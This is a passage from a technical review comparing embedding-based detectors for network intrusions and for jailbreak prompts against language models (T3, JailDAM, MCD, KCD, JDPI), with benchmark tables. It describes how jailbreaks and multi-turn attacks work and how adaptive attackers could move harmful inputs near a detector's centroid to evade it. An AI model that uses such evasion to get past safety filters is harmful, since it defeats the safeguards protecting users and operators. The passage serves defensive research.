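In a separate experiment that left out two other attack classes, Wilkie and colleagues measured how far each kind of traffic lay from the benign centroid. The average cosines convert to angles of about 5 degrees for benign flows, 17 for unseen attacks and 157 for known attacks. The researchers describe unseen attacks as orthogonal to the centroid, but 17 degrees is far from the 90 that would require. The detector worked despite this small angle because benign traffic was tightly clustered around the centroid.

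The gap between 5 and 17 degrees is small, so the method can tolerate only small changes in benign traffic. Wilkie and colleagues leave tests on other networks to future work.

This result depended on the training loss. With an ordinary contrastive loss, unseen attacks were on average closer to the benign centroid than benign flows were, so the centroid was nearly useless as a reference. A simple classifier trained on examples of the unseen attacks could still separate their embeddings from those of benign traffic.

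#### The centroid against its alternatives

Wilkie and colleagues also replaced the centroid with other reference points and measured AUROC on validation data:

| Reference | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Centroid | 99.9633% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.9627% |
| Medoid (the most central training example) | 99.9627% |
| Median | 99.9622% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.5% |

The centroid ranked first, but its lead of about a thousandth of a percentage point over the next three is too small to matter. The experiment did not test contaminated training data, where trimming should help most.

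Wilkie and colleagues attribute the failure of nearest-neighbour distance to the loss, which shapes benign traffic into a single cluster that a centroid summarizes well. Stray benign flows may also have contributed. The cosine distances of benign flows from the centroid averaged 0.004 but had a standard deviation of 0.063, as would happen if about one flow in a thousand landed near the known attacks on the opposite side of the sphere. A few such flows in the training data would give almost every known attack a close benign neighbour while barely moving the centroid. A larger $k$ might have reduced this problem.

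An extension called CLOSR also identifies the type of attack. It gives each known class its own projection and centroid, so each added class requires another projection. CLOSR separated unseen attacks from known classes with an AUROC of 97.4%, compared with 80.1% for the best competing method.

### Modelling only acceptable prompts

A jailbreak is an input designed to get around the safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. New jailbreaks appear constantly, so some researchers model acceptable prompts and flag whatever deviates from them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that this approach spares defenders from listing every kind of harm, and that adversarial prompts have to deviate from ordinary language to work.

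A single average describes safe prompts poorly. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance to the safe average separated them with an AUROC of 73.3%, while Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how the safe texts spread around that average, reached 94.4%. If the embeddings had length one, as in the rest of their method, the centroid-angle score would give the same AUROC as Euclidean distance.

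The full method, T3, embeds about 40,000 safe prompts with three text encoders and doesn't use a centroid. For each new prompt and encoder, it computes four measures of how the prompt fits among its neighbours, such as whether it lies within the neighbourhood of any safe prompt. It then fits a model to the 12 numbers for safe prompts and flags prompts whose numbers are unlikely under that model. Two of the four measures depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so the same prompt can get different scores in different batches.

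The table compares the AUROC of one version of T3, which uses a one-class support vector machine, with the best AUROC among the safety models and commercial filters tested.

| Benchmark | T3 | Best safety model or filter |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 92.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 89.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 83.7% |
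| HarmBench | 81.0% | 88.9% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 84.2% |

T3 did very well on toxic language, where insults and slurs make a text unlike ordinary instructions. Both versions of T3 trailed on four of the six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks. This may be because a harmful request can use entirely ordinary language. But T3 reached an AUROC of 98% on one set of harmful requests disguised as study questions, so a harmless tone alone doesn't make a prompt look typical.

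Ganguly and colleagues also ran tests on a dataset of paired responses, where people had marked one of each pair as better. The better responses served as safe examples, although many contained toxic material. No method they tested did much better than guessing. They conclude that the approach depends on carefully chosen safe data, and they suggest passing borderline prompts to a system that reasons about intent.

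Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, extend the idea to models that accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains only on safe inputs but also uses a list of unsafe concepts, which a language model writes from a content policy. It works as follows:

1. Embed the input with CLIP and measure its similarity to every unsafe concept.
2. Compress and rebuild this list of similarities with an autoencoder trained on safe inputs.
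3. Flag the input if the rebuilt list differs too much from the original.

JailDAM replaces rarely used concepts while it runs. Its AUROC across three jailbreak collections was 95.5%, compared with 85.1% for the best competing method. All the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet, one collection of questions about images, so the test gives little evidence of how JailDAM handles other kinds of harmless input.

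### Adding harmful prompts as a second reference group

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tested JailDAM on harmless inputs from other sources, including questions about medical images. Its AUROC fell from 91.3% to 70.6%, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. The share of jailbreaks it caught fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%. More harmless inputs could explain the fall in correct flags but not the fall in AUROC, so JailDAM was misclassifying unfamiliar harmless inputs as harmful.

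JailDAM's original benchmark was also easy. Hua and colleagues fitted a plain Mahalanobis distance to 414 examples, all harmless, using embeddings from a middle layer of LLaVA, an image-and-text model. This detector had an AUROC of 99.4% on the benchmark, so a high score there is weak evidence for modelling only acceptable prompts.

Their own approach compares an input with known harmful examples too. One version, Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD), fits a Gaussian to each harmless and each harmful dataset and computes

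$$s(x) = \min_{b} D_b(x) - \min_{h} D_h(x)$$

where $D_b$ and $D_h$ are the Mahalanobis distances to harmless dataset $b$ and harmful dataset $h$. A high score means that the input lies closer to harmful examples. The other version, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example in each group. Both approximate the density ratio discussed earlier, with harmful inputs in place of OOD ones.

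The two approaches give different results for inputs that are far from both the harmless and the harmful examples. Suppose a medical question lies 50 degrees from the harmless examples and 85 from the harmful ones. A detector with a single threshold of 30 degrees flags it, while relative distance correctly accepts it. But relative distance would also accept a new kind of attack, which might lie 50 degrees from the harmless examples and 70 from the harmful ones, and which the single threshold would catch.

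Hua and colleagues tested how much this matters using a varied mix of harmless and harmful inputs. For JailbreakV-28K, one of the jailbreak datasets, they trained on two types of attack and tested on a third. The table shows results for LLaVA.

| Detector | AUROC | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 78.9% | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for harmful inputs | 91.5% | 93.4% | 24.4% |
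| KCD | 97.7% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | 98.6% | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence that a second reference group helps, because both use CLIP embeddings. Adding harmful examples raised AUROC by 12.6 points. KCD and MCD scored higher still, partly because they use LLaVA's internal embeddings and a small network trained to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. Even MCD flagged 15% of harmless inputs at its chosen threshold, which is far too many for a service whose users rarely attempt jailbreaks.

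KCD and MCD, which use relative distance, could not detect multi-turn attacks without examples. In these attacks, a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful over several messages. After Hua and colleagues added 5 to 10 examples to the training data, detection improved greatly, and precision on the original data held up. Examples of known attacks therefore help the detector catch similar new ones, but an operator has to notice a very different kind of attack before the detector can learn it.

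### Prototypes against a trained classifier

If labelled harmful prompts are available, an operator could simply train a classifier on them. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compare this option with prototypes on the same embeddings. Their detector, JDPI, first fine-tunes a text encoder with a contrastive loss that treats harmful and harmless prompts as two classes. It then divides each group into 4 to 12 clusters and uses the cluster averages as prototypes. If $d_h$ and $d_b$ are the cosine distances from a new prompt to the nearest harmful and harmless prototypes, its harmfulness score is

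$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d_h - d_b)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. The score depends only on the difference between the distances, so JDPI also measures relative distance.

The table compares JDPI with a logistic classifier on three benchmarks. BeaverTails labels pairs of questions and answers, while the other two label prompts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, JDPI | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, JDPI |
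|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 94.4% | 94.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 95.5% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| BeaverTails | 82.2% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.7% |

JDPI nearly matched the classifier on the first two benchmarks and trailed by almost two points on the third. It used 69% to 75% fewer labelled examples on these benchmarks, because it needs no separate training set for a classifier. Contrastive fine-tuning of the encoder raised JDPI's accuracy by 9 to 18 points across four benchmarks.

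Qiu and Li also tried to separate different kinds of harmful prompt from each other. On WildGuardMix, this made the harmful clusters much more distinct but, as in other cases, made detection worse. JDPI's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 96.1% because harmful and harmless prompts became less separate.

When trained on one benchmark and tested on another, JDPI raised fewer false alarms than the classifier (33% against 47%) but missed more harmful inputs (26% against 17%). These are averages over 12 pairs of benchmarks. Average AUROC was almost the same, at 76.9% for JDPI and 76.4% for the classifier, so the two separated harmful from harmless inputs about equally well. The difference in errors mostly reflects where their thresholds fell on the new data, and an operator could probably get a similar balance from the classifier by raising its threshold.

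Results on multi-turn conversations were less stable. In one test, the classifier flagged every conversation, while JDPI caught 96% of the harmful ones and flagged 22% of the others. But JDPI's advantage in this test depended heavily on when training stopped. When Qiu and Li used a version of the encoder saved one stage earlier, the classifier was more accurate than JDPI, by 87.6% to 83.5%.

### Attackers who adapt

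An attacker who can shape inputs or training data may be able to move the embeddings of harmful inputs close to a class centroid. A percentile threshold doesn't protect against this, and a test on a new type of attack measures the risk only if the attacker designed it to evade the detector.

Yang, Lie and Papernot tested CADE against attackers who targeted both the detector and the malware classifier it accompanies. They found that attacks that worked on the classifier did not always work well on the detector. This suggests that a separate detector can add some protection, but it does not show that one would stop a determined attacker.

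Wilkie and colleagues say they have not tested CLAD against adversarial attacks or contaminated training data. The main jailbreak results for JailDAM, T3, KCD, MCD and JDPI all come from fixed collections of attacks, and such results can become outdated quickly. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) notes that the evidence for existing language-model safeguards covers only known attacks, and that attackers got around many of these safeguards soon after deployment.
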